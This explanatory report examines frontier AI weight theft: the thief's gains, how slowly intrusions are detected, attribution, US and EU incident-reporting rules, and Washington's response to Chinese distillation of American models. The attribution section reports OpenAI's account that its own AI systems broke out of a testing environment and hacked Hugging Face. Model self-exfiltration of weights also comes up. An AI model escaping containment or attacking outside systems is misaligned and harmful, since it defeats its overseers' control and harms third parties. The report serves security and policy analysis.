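# How a developer or government might respond to the theft of frontier AI model weights

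## What does a thief gain, and a victim lose, when frontier weights are stolen?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. RAND, an American research organisation, defines weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model, and frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. Weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files and has enough suitable chips can run the model, or train it further for other purposes, without the developer's consent.

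The companies that build the most capable models, most of them American, guard the weight files closely. Weight theft means copying those files without authorisation. When the thief is a rival state, the loss concerns the developer's government as well as its shareholders, and both the developer and the government have to decide how to respond.

A theft can change the course of an AI race in two ways. The direct effect comes from the thief's use of the model, such as when a state runs its copy to find flaws in foreign software or to speed up its own AI research. The reaction effect comes from how the victim, its government and its other rivals respond. For example, the developer might cut short its safety testing to win back time, or the government might take over the laboratory.

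### A finished model without the training bill

The victim of a weight theft still has its model, so it can keep serving customers and training the successor. But it loses some or all of its lead, which is the number of months a rival would need to reach the same capability.

The thief skips that time and most of the expense. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a US House committee, Mahmood (2026) argued that stolen weights would reproduce a frontier model's full capabilities with none of the training cost, and that the thief could use them immediately. The thief saves more than the price of one training run. Mahmood noted that research and experiments take up most of the computing power at many frontier developers, and that a finished model embodies the results of that work.

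The thief can also alter the model in ways that a paying customer can't. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay on attackers' motives, Banerjee points out that whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to drop its safety restrictions and then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development.

Stealing a developer's algorithms or code, rather than its weights, does not give the thief a working model. Trade secrets such as training methods help a rival build its own models, but only after considerable further work. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking more than two thousand pages of such secrets. The pages described, among other things, how Google runs its AI data centres, but did not include a model he could run. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that a packaging error had exposed around 500,000 lines of source code from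 Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The leak did not include the weights, so anyone who downloaded the code still needed Anthropic for the model itself.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, copies some of the other model's abilities without requiring its weights. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A distiller gets an imitation and has to pay to train it.

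### What the thief still lacks

A thief's most obvious shortage is chips. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips and none of the economies of scale of a company like OpenAI. Even if the victim had not released the model, it could do so and undercut the thief. These disadvantages matter much less to a thief that wants the model only for a few tasks of its own.

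The thief also gets little of the know-how needed to build the next model. According to Banerjee, weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer made it. But if the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief might be able to extract secrets by questioning it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) similarly said that stolen designs are not enough to build the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that keeping one running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads. Lohn expects this protection to weaken, because companies are now writing down more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it.

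A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the victim keeps improving the original. How quickly the copy loses its value depends partly on how soon free models match it. Some developers publish their weights, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January. The difference was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that lag holds, a thief who copies a newly released model has something better than a free download for roughly four months. Banerjee supposes that some states might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, but for this reason doubts that the market would be worth much.

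The gains and losses are different if the developer has not released the model. Banerjee's example is a future model that makes its developer's AI research five times faster. Taken at face value, this means that each month the developer does five months' worth of research and extends its lead over a rival without such a model by four months' worth. A rival that stole a copy could prevent much of that increase, though it would still be short of chips for experiments. The developer would still have the model too, so the theft alone wouldn't put the thief ahead.

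A milder case arose in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Mozilla had used a preview of it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Lohn thought China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do, since nobody there could try it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* makes the same judgement about incentives.

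Still, Beijing may not want every American model it can get. Lohn described Chinese incentives as mixed. China blocks American AI services, favours domestic chips even when this causes shortages, and has reason to fear that a foreign model might carry a hidden trigger. Its companies have mostly competed for wide adoption by giving away models that are good enough for many uses.

### Ord's argument about running costs

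The shortage of chips is the basis of a more general argument that weights are becoming less worth stealing. The philosopher Toby Ord made it in 2025, when developers had begun to get large gains from inference, the computing a model does each time it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, used a rule of thumb for comparing this with computing spent on pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. An order of magnitude here is a factor of ten:

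effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Suppose that training stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while developers spend a hundred times more on inference. The model would then perform as if its developer had spent about 25 times more on pre-training, but the user pays for the extra inference on every task. A thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord, citing Epoch AI, took to be falling about fourfold a year. The thief must still pay to run the model, and if it were used on anything like the scale of the leading models, that would cost far more than the theft saved.

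The argument follows from its premises, but they only partly describe the models of 2026. Training continued past the GPT-4 level. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that developers were still training larger models and getting better performance from them. It also found that a growing share of the gains came from work done after the initial training. Much of that work changes the weights, so a thief would get the benefit. Ord allowed for something like this in a second scenario, in which a laboratory uses costly inference to produce better training material for its next model. That model's weights then contain the results of the spending, so by Ord's logic weights become more valuable again.

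The premise about running costs has held up better, since Bengio and colleagues also reported that letting models compute for longer before they answer produces particularly large gains on hard reasoning tasks. How much this limits a thief depends on how much the thief wants to do. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. A thief with a hundredth of those chips could run tens of thousands of copies. If each copy needed a hundred times more inference, the thief could run only hundreds, which would be far too few for a commercial service but possibly plenty for an intelligence agency with a few important targets.

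Another problem with valuing weights at the training cost they save is that it assumes the thief could have trained the model itself. At a fourfold annual fall, the cost of training drops by a little more than half in seven months. A patient rival might wait for the lower cost, but a state that thinks it is in a race values having the model seven months sooner. Ord's argument seems right about mass commercial use of a stolen model but much weaker for a restricted model like Mythos.

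### How large the American lead is

The usual estimate of the American lead over China is seven months. Mahmood gave Congress this figure in April 2026, citing a January analysis by Epoch AI, which scores models on a single index of capability. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Lohn, also testifying in April, put the lead at about half a year. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese developers might slip to as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

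Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A gap in scores can't be converted directly into time, and even a small one may take months to close. Estimates in months depend on the method of comparison, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Developers release models in steps, so a Chinese model rarely matches the score of an earlier American one exactly. An analyst can compare it with the next American model above, the next one below, or a smooth curve through all the American models, and each comparison gives a different number of months. None of these figures covers models that laboratories have not released.

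The American lead in computing power is much wider. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, estimates that the United States had about ten times as much total computing power as China, worth one to two years of progress. The essay also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much capacity as China in 2026 if there were no chip smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Open sales of advanced American chips to China would cut that ratio to about two. Washington loosened its export controls in late 2025, but Lohn testified that, according to the US commerce secretary, China had bought none of the newly permitted chips by April 2026.

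A thief who copied the best released American model would, on average, gain about seven months in capability and remain far behind in chips. A thief who also took the developer's training methods might gain more. Mahmood warned that stolen trade secrets could let Chinese developers leapfrog years of American research investment. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) used interviews and a workshop to ask specialists from industry, government and civil society which AI security tasks matter most. The specialists rated a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the most important.

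### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways (Microsoft's email systems, for example). That still appears true in December 2026. The closest case in 2026 came in April, when outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos. They could use the model, but this did not give them its weights. One security specialist told Fortune that if members of an online forum could get in, China must have done so already. This is a guess based on China's presumed abilities, and no evidence of a theft has emerged since.

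Mahmood made the stronger claim to Congress that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. The claim comes from an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, and nobody has publicly confirmed it.

Model weights are hard to protect. RAND's study, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises, identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with benchmark protections against more capable attackers than the last. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and they expect some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, to take years.

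The absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Mahmood warned that intruders could copy weights and go undetected for long periods. Banerjee expects that openly using a stolen American model would hurt a state diplomatically, so a state that stole one would also have good reason to keep quiet. The first public sign of a theft may well have to come from the victim.

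## How would the victim find out, and whom would it have to tell?

A weight theft doesn't interrupt the developer's operations, so it may go unnoticed. The developer could find out through its own security monitoring, from an informant, or from an intelligence agency that has seen signs of the stolen copy abroad. It might also notice that a rival's model behaves suspiciously like its own. None of these routes is quick or certain, and a developer may suspect a theft for a long time without being able to confirm it or rule it out.

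### How long intruders go unnoticed

The most useful recent figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for clients in many industries. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of the company's investigations during 2025. The median intruder spent 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. In cases of espionage, and in those involving North Korean IT workers, the median was 122 days. Detection has become faster since 2015, when the overall median was 146 days, according to Fixed Intel, a site that reposted figures from the same study.

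Those 122 days are about as long as the best open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If a spy copied a new model soon after getting in, the developer would, in the median case, discover the intrusion at about the time when anyone could download an equally good model. By then the thief would already have had most of the benefit. A spy who needed three months to reach the weights would have had much less time with them. The true median for espionage is probably higher, though, because Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. Frontier developers may do better than Mandiant's average client, since they know which files a thief would want most.

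Long intrusions can also outlast the victim's logs. Kutscher describes some that lasted nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep their logs for only 90. At least half of the espionage cases lasted longer than 90 days. Once the logs are gone, investigators may be unable to determine how the intruder got in or everything the intruder did. An AI developer might therefore establish that a foreign service had been inside its network but never learn whether the weights were stolen.

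### Word from outside

According to Kutscher, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Fixed Intel reports that an outside party notified the victim in another 34%. Extortionists presumably revealed the intrusion in most of the remaining cases, but a spy would have no reason to do so.

If a state stole the weights, the most valuable outside party would be an intelligence agency, which might overhear foreign officials discussing the stolen model. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warned that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than American leaders do. It argued that American intelligence should look for foreign operations against AI developers and quickly pass on what it finds, following an existing programme that gives operators of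 critical infrastructure classified briefings on threats. But an agency that reveals how it knows something may lose the source, so a developer might get only a vague or late warning.

### When a rival's model looks familiar

Fingerprinting methods test whether one model derives from another by looking for traits that survive later changes. A developer can also embed an ownership mark in its weights, but *AttnDiff* (2026) points out that the mark can't protect a copy stolen before it was added. A thief can also try to hide a model's origin, and according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), common alterations can obscure it while preserving the model's main abilities.

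The larger difficulty is that the owner can examine every part of its own model but may be able to reach the suspect only through an online service, by sending it questions and reading the answers, as *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes. Those answers are weaker evidence than the weights would be. *TokenPrint* (2026) gave 32 models the same 250 factual prompts and compared the sets of words that each model ranked as most likely. It scored each pair of sets by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of different words in both together. Models with closer known relationships tended to have higher scores, but the paper does not treat the scores as reliable proof of exact origin. Some of the models tested had the same training data but separate weights, so a similarity doesn't have to mean copying. Distillation adds to the confusion because it also produces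 a model that answers like the original.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared statistical patterns in the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, with those of Qwen-2.5 14B, from its competitor Alibaba. It found an average correlation of 0.927, far above the usual similarity between models, and concluded that Huawei's model appeared to derive from Alibaba's. Huawei denied it. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so this was not a weight theft. Huawei had published its model's weights too, which gave its accusers the best evidence they could hope for. An intelligence agency running a stolen model for its own analysts would not publish the weights or offer an online service that outsiders could test. Comparing models is therefore likely to expose only a thief who uses the model in public, and it can also cast suspicion on a company that stole nothing.

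### Establishing who did it

Attribution means working out who carried out an intrusion and how certain that conclusion is. Investigators compare the intruders' tools, servers and habits with those of known groups. This takes time, and a careful intruder can imitate someone else. Governments can add evidence from spies and intercepted communications, which companies lack.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how wrong a first guess about the attacker could be. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported OpenAI's account that its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. An investigator who saw only a skilled attack on an AI firm might well have made a foreign state a leading suspect, and would probably not have considered a rival laboratory's test.

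A government would need to know who stole the weights to take most actions against the thief, such as imposing sanctions or bringing charges. If nobody could identify the thief, the response would tend to focus on the developer instead. The developer could improve its security or work faster, and the government could tighten its control of the laboratory. The developer would also have to decide how much to speed up without knowing whether a criminal group with few chips or a state with many has the copy.

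If attribution takes half a year, a threat meant to stop the thief from using the model comes too late to be of much use. Even a government that is sure of the culprit may be unable to show its evidence without exposing a source, which makes it harder to win over allies or justify retaliation in public.

### The first days

Shutting the intruder out immediately, as the developer would probably want to do, can destroy evidence and warn the intruder to hide elsewhere in the network. Investigators therefore try to preserve logs and copies of the affected machines first, and then close all the known routes at the same time. But if the intruder is still copying files, waiting gives them time to take more. Even after closing the routes, the developer cannot be sure the intruder is gone, since Kutscher reports that some intruders' tools routinely survive a standard clean-up and a restart.

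The team also has to work out what the intruder took. A developer keeps many versions of a model, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI companies, notes that some may have few or no safety measures. A thief who copied one of those wouldn't need to remove the safeguards. It matters just as much whether the model was already on sale or was unreleased, with abilities no outsider knew about. If the logs are gone, the developer may have to assume that the intruder took the most dangerous version they had access to.

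Other AI developers need an early warning, because the same intruder may be inside their networks. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, as Mythos is, the makers of widely used software also need a warning. They can use the developer's own copy to find and fix flaws, much as Mozilla did with Firefox, before the thief exploits them. This is one of the few steps that make the stolen copy less useful.

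Neither the developer nor a government can get the stolen copy back. The thief runs the weights on its own machines, so the developer can't shut them off remotely. A court can order a company in its jurisdiction to delete a file, but it can't enforce such an order against a foreign intelligence service. Even a thief who agreed to delete the weights couldn't prove that no other copy existed.

### What four companies did

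In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of its technology. Jackson's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024) reports that executives told the staff and the board that April, but kept it from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The public learned of it in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

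OpenAI did not tell the FBI either, because its executives did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government. The company made that judgment without the agencies best placed to check it, so any mistake would be harder to discover. Fortune (2024) connects the breach to a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, who told the board that the company was doing too little to keep China from stealing its secrets.

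Weights leaked in two other cases, though neither involved spies. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating, and programmers soon had a version running on a laptop. Meta kept giving researchers access, and that July it released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

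In January 2024 a model of unknown origin appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French developer Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a watermarked version of an old model. The resemblance led to the leak's discovery because the leaker had published the weights and Mistral had watermarked them.

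Neither company treated its leak as an emergency, and neither seems to have changed its plans because of it. But many outside researchers already had LLaMA, and Mistral had moved on to better models. Although these cases are good evidence that nobody can recall published weights, they are a poor guide to how a developer would react if a rival state stole its best unreleased model.

The fourth case involved a much more sensitive model, but not its weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. The information came from an unnamed person, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says screenshots and a live demonstration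 supported it. The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity purposes.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The wording suggests that the company learned of the access from the report, though Anthropic did not say so. The Next Web adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. A developer can shut off this kind of access, unlike a stolen copy, because the model still runs on machines that the developer or its partners control. The press did not always distinguish between the two. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, described unauthorised access, but a politician who read only the headline could have thought that the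 model itself had leaked.

### What the law requires

Whether a developer must report a theft depends on where it operates. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a theft that has not yet killed or injured anyone falls outside this definition.

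California's legislators deliberately narrowed the law. A legislative analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary of the bill, also identifies the injury condition as a recent addition.

New York followed with its RAISE Act. The earlier version made the unauthorised disclosure of weights reportable if it raised the risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, who took up the amended text in January. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead uses California's injury condition. The final law has the same wording, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance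 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The text before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same condition. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill's deadlines.

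The European Union's code of practice differs from all three. Developers that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody has been injured. The European Commission's text expressly includes the exfiltration of weights, meaning their removal from secure storage by an unauthorised person or by the model itself.

| Text | Must a developer report a theft that has injured nobody? | Who receives incident reports | Deadline |
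|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
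| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Five days after becoming aware of the model's involvement |

The three state laws also set a 24-hour reporting deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover a theft by someone who is still planning an attack, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft becomes one only after it has injured somebody. Alston & Bird seems to read California's law more broadly, treating imminent danger as an exception to the requirement that harm has already occurred. A cautious developer would report such a theft, but a reluctant one could use the wording to justify waiting.

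A theft by an AI system acting on its own might also be reportable under the state laws as catastrophic harm. That includes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, when a frontier model carries out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. A lawyer could argue that stolen weights qualify, though the victim still has its own copy and so has arguably not lost any property.

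Large developers must publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, and California and New York forbid them from making materially misleading statements about whether they follow it. Even if a company can lawfully say nothing about a theft, it might break the law by telling the public that its protections had worked as described. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little compared with the value of a frontier model.

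The EU duty also has weaknesses. The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the underlying law. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcement only in August 2026. The code also ties reporting to the "involvement" of the developer's model in a breach, a word that fits a model that helps in an attack better than one that a human thief copies. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident takes precedence over the code, and it covers serious harm to property but doesn't mention weight theft. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the reporting criteria among the questions that the code leaves open.

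Still, the explicit mention of exfiltration is more naturally read as creating a duty to report, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger it. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An American developer that had signed the code could therefore have to report to the AI Office within five days, while none of the three state laws required it to tell an American authority.

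### A 24-hour rule for national security

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a stricter system for the United States. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. The developer would then have to tell a government agency about any event that weakened a claim in that case, immediately if possible and within 24 hours at most. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause, and order other developers to fix the same weakness.

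Ortega modelled this on rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where companies must report many events that have harmed nobody. In 2024, an American nuclear operator notified its regulator that a backup containment system had been out of action for eight hours, though there was no prospect of a meltdown. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill. Stolen weights resemble an escaped organism in that any injuries would come later, which supports a short deadline. But the agency might be able to do less about a theft, because it couldn't contain a file by quarantining the people exposed to it.

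Whether a developer would have to report a theft under Ortega's rule depends on what it had claimed. If its case relied on safeguards that stop the model from helping attackers, a theft would weaken the case, because the thief can remove them. If it relied on tests showing that the model was not capable enough to help, the claim might still hold after the theft, and the developer might not have to report it. Ortega acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency could check each case before release.

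A bigger gap is that the proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it leaves out the theft of an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for models they use internally. It would be simpler to list weight theft itself as a reportable event, whether or not the model had been released. Reporting would then not depend on how the developer had worded its claims.

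### Silence or an early call

Without a clear duty to report, the choice is largely up to the company. News of a theft could alarm customers and investors, bring lawsuits, and would reveal to the thief how much the investigators know. The developer might also be wrong about what happened. Even an early announcement may not be well received. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in while it was still investigating, and Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported calls for more transparency.

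Most of these worries are about telling the public, and a developer could instead tell the government in confidence. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. But the exemptions cover incidents as the laws define them, and it isn't clear that a voluntary report of a theft that caused no injuries would qualify.

Reporting the theft confidentially would bring the developer help it can't get elsewhere. The Cipher Brief's article argues that private companies lack the tools and legal powers to counter a state. An intelligence agency might also recognise an intruder whom the company had taken for a lone criminal, and it could warn other laboratories so that the developer didn't have to approach its competitors. If the developer reports early, more of the logs will still exist. The theft may not stay secret for long anyway. OpenAI told its whole staff about the 2023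 breach, and The New York Times reported it about fifteen months later.

Executives may also hesitate to report a theft because the government might respond by locking down the laboratory or taking it over. If they expect that, they will want to be very sure of the theft before they report it. Their investigation could easily take weeks, on top of the months that a spy may already have spent inside the network, and the thief would have the model all that time. A government that wants early reports would probably do better to tell developers in advance how it would respond to them.

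## How did the United States respond when it found its models being copied by distillation?

No government has yet had to respond in public to a weight theft. The closest case is the dispute over distillation, which involves the same companies and governments that a weight theft probably would. Since early 2025, American developers have accused Chinese competitors of training on American models' answers without permission. The US government took almost 15 months to issue a formal policy, and by mid-November 2026 it had not punished any of the accused firms for distillation.

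### From a complaint to a White House memo

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek alarmed investors with a cheap model that competed with American ones. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of this but did not describe it (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on material collected from the web and did not intentionally use data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). Some of that material may still have come from ChatGPT, since people post its answers online.

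For the next year the developers mostly had to defend themselves. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the firms went through resellers. Anthropic traced them through internet addresses, shared payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

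Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Releasing better models sooner is therefore a poor defence against distillation, because the distiller can train on the better model's outputs.

Banning accounts didn't help much either, because the resellers replaced them. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes a reseller that lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

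In early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Competition law limited this sharing. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that narrow exchanges about security would probably be legal, but that without clearer official guidance, cautious company lawyers would want to review each one. CNAS adds that cloud companies, which also sell access to the models, may have promised customers not to show their prompts to the developers. A distiller can therefore spread requests over several providers so that none of them sees the whole campaign.

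The White House set out its position on 23 April 2026 in a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major American response to the companies' complaints. Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised that the government would share information with developers, help them coordinate, work with them on defences and "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable, but he did not announce any penalties. He also conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported.

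On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to name distillers and allow it to sanction them. On 24 April the State Department told its posts around the world to warn other governments about Chinese distillation, and it protested separately to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations "groundless" and an attack on China's progress in AI. Trump was due to visit Xi Jinping in Beijing a few weeks later, and the newspaper Dawn noted that the accusations could disturb a truce the two countries had reached the previous October.

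### A larger campaign over the summer

If Anthropic is right, the warnings did not stop the copying. On 10 June it wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, far more than the three earlier campaigns combined. The operators allegedly started on 22 April, the day before the memo, and continued until 5 June, averaging about 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

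The government could already penalise companies by adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell to listed companies, and licences are hard to obtain. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies as national security risks. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had still not listed them by June because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. That month the Pentagon added Alibaba to its own list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba is contesting the listing, which Freifeld does not attribute to distillation. The Commerce Department took its most forceful action that June against Anthropic, restricting its newest models two days after the company sent its letter.

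On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's recently released model, Fable, to build Kimi K3. He wrote on X that Moonshot had an internal platform for switching between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) noted that he did not explain how the government knew this. Moonshot said that K3 performed close to the frontier but trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

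### The September advisory and China's answer

The government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development work and said that the firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

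That last phrase means only that the government probably knew what its companies were doing, not that it ordered or paid for it. The agencies published no intelligence to support the claim.

They recommended three steps to American AI companies:

- look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum allowance;
- subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that training on them brings less benefit;
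- compare notes with other developers, cloud providers and resellers, to spot campaigns that no single company can see.

All three are jobs for the companies. The second could also hurt honest customers, because a developer would deliberately give worse answers to any customer it wrongly suspected.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. In July the ministry had claimed more specifically that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It now warned of "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. Beijing had by then put up with public accusations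 for months, and it reserved retaliation for American measures that would do real damage.

### What slowed the distillers

The US government took little further action against the firms themselves that autumn. As of mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, and the administration had not issued a comprehensive new policy on it (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). On 22 October, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed another bill, which would have a federal standards agency write guidance for companies (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the April bill (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

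The developers' own defences seem to have achieved more. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation with Claude, a method distillers had used to draw out its reasoning. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 26 November 2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame.

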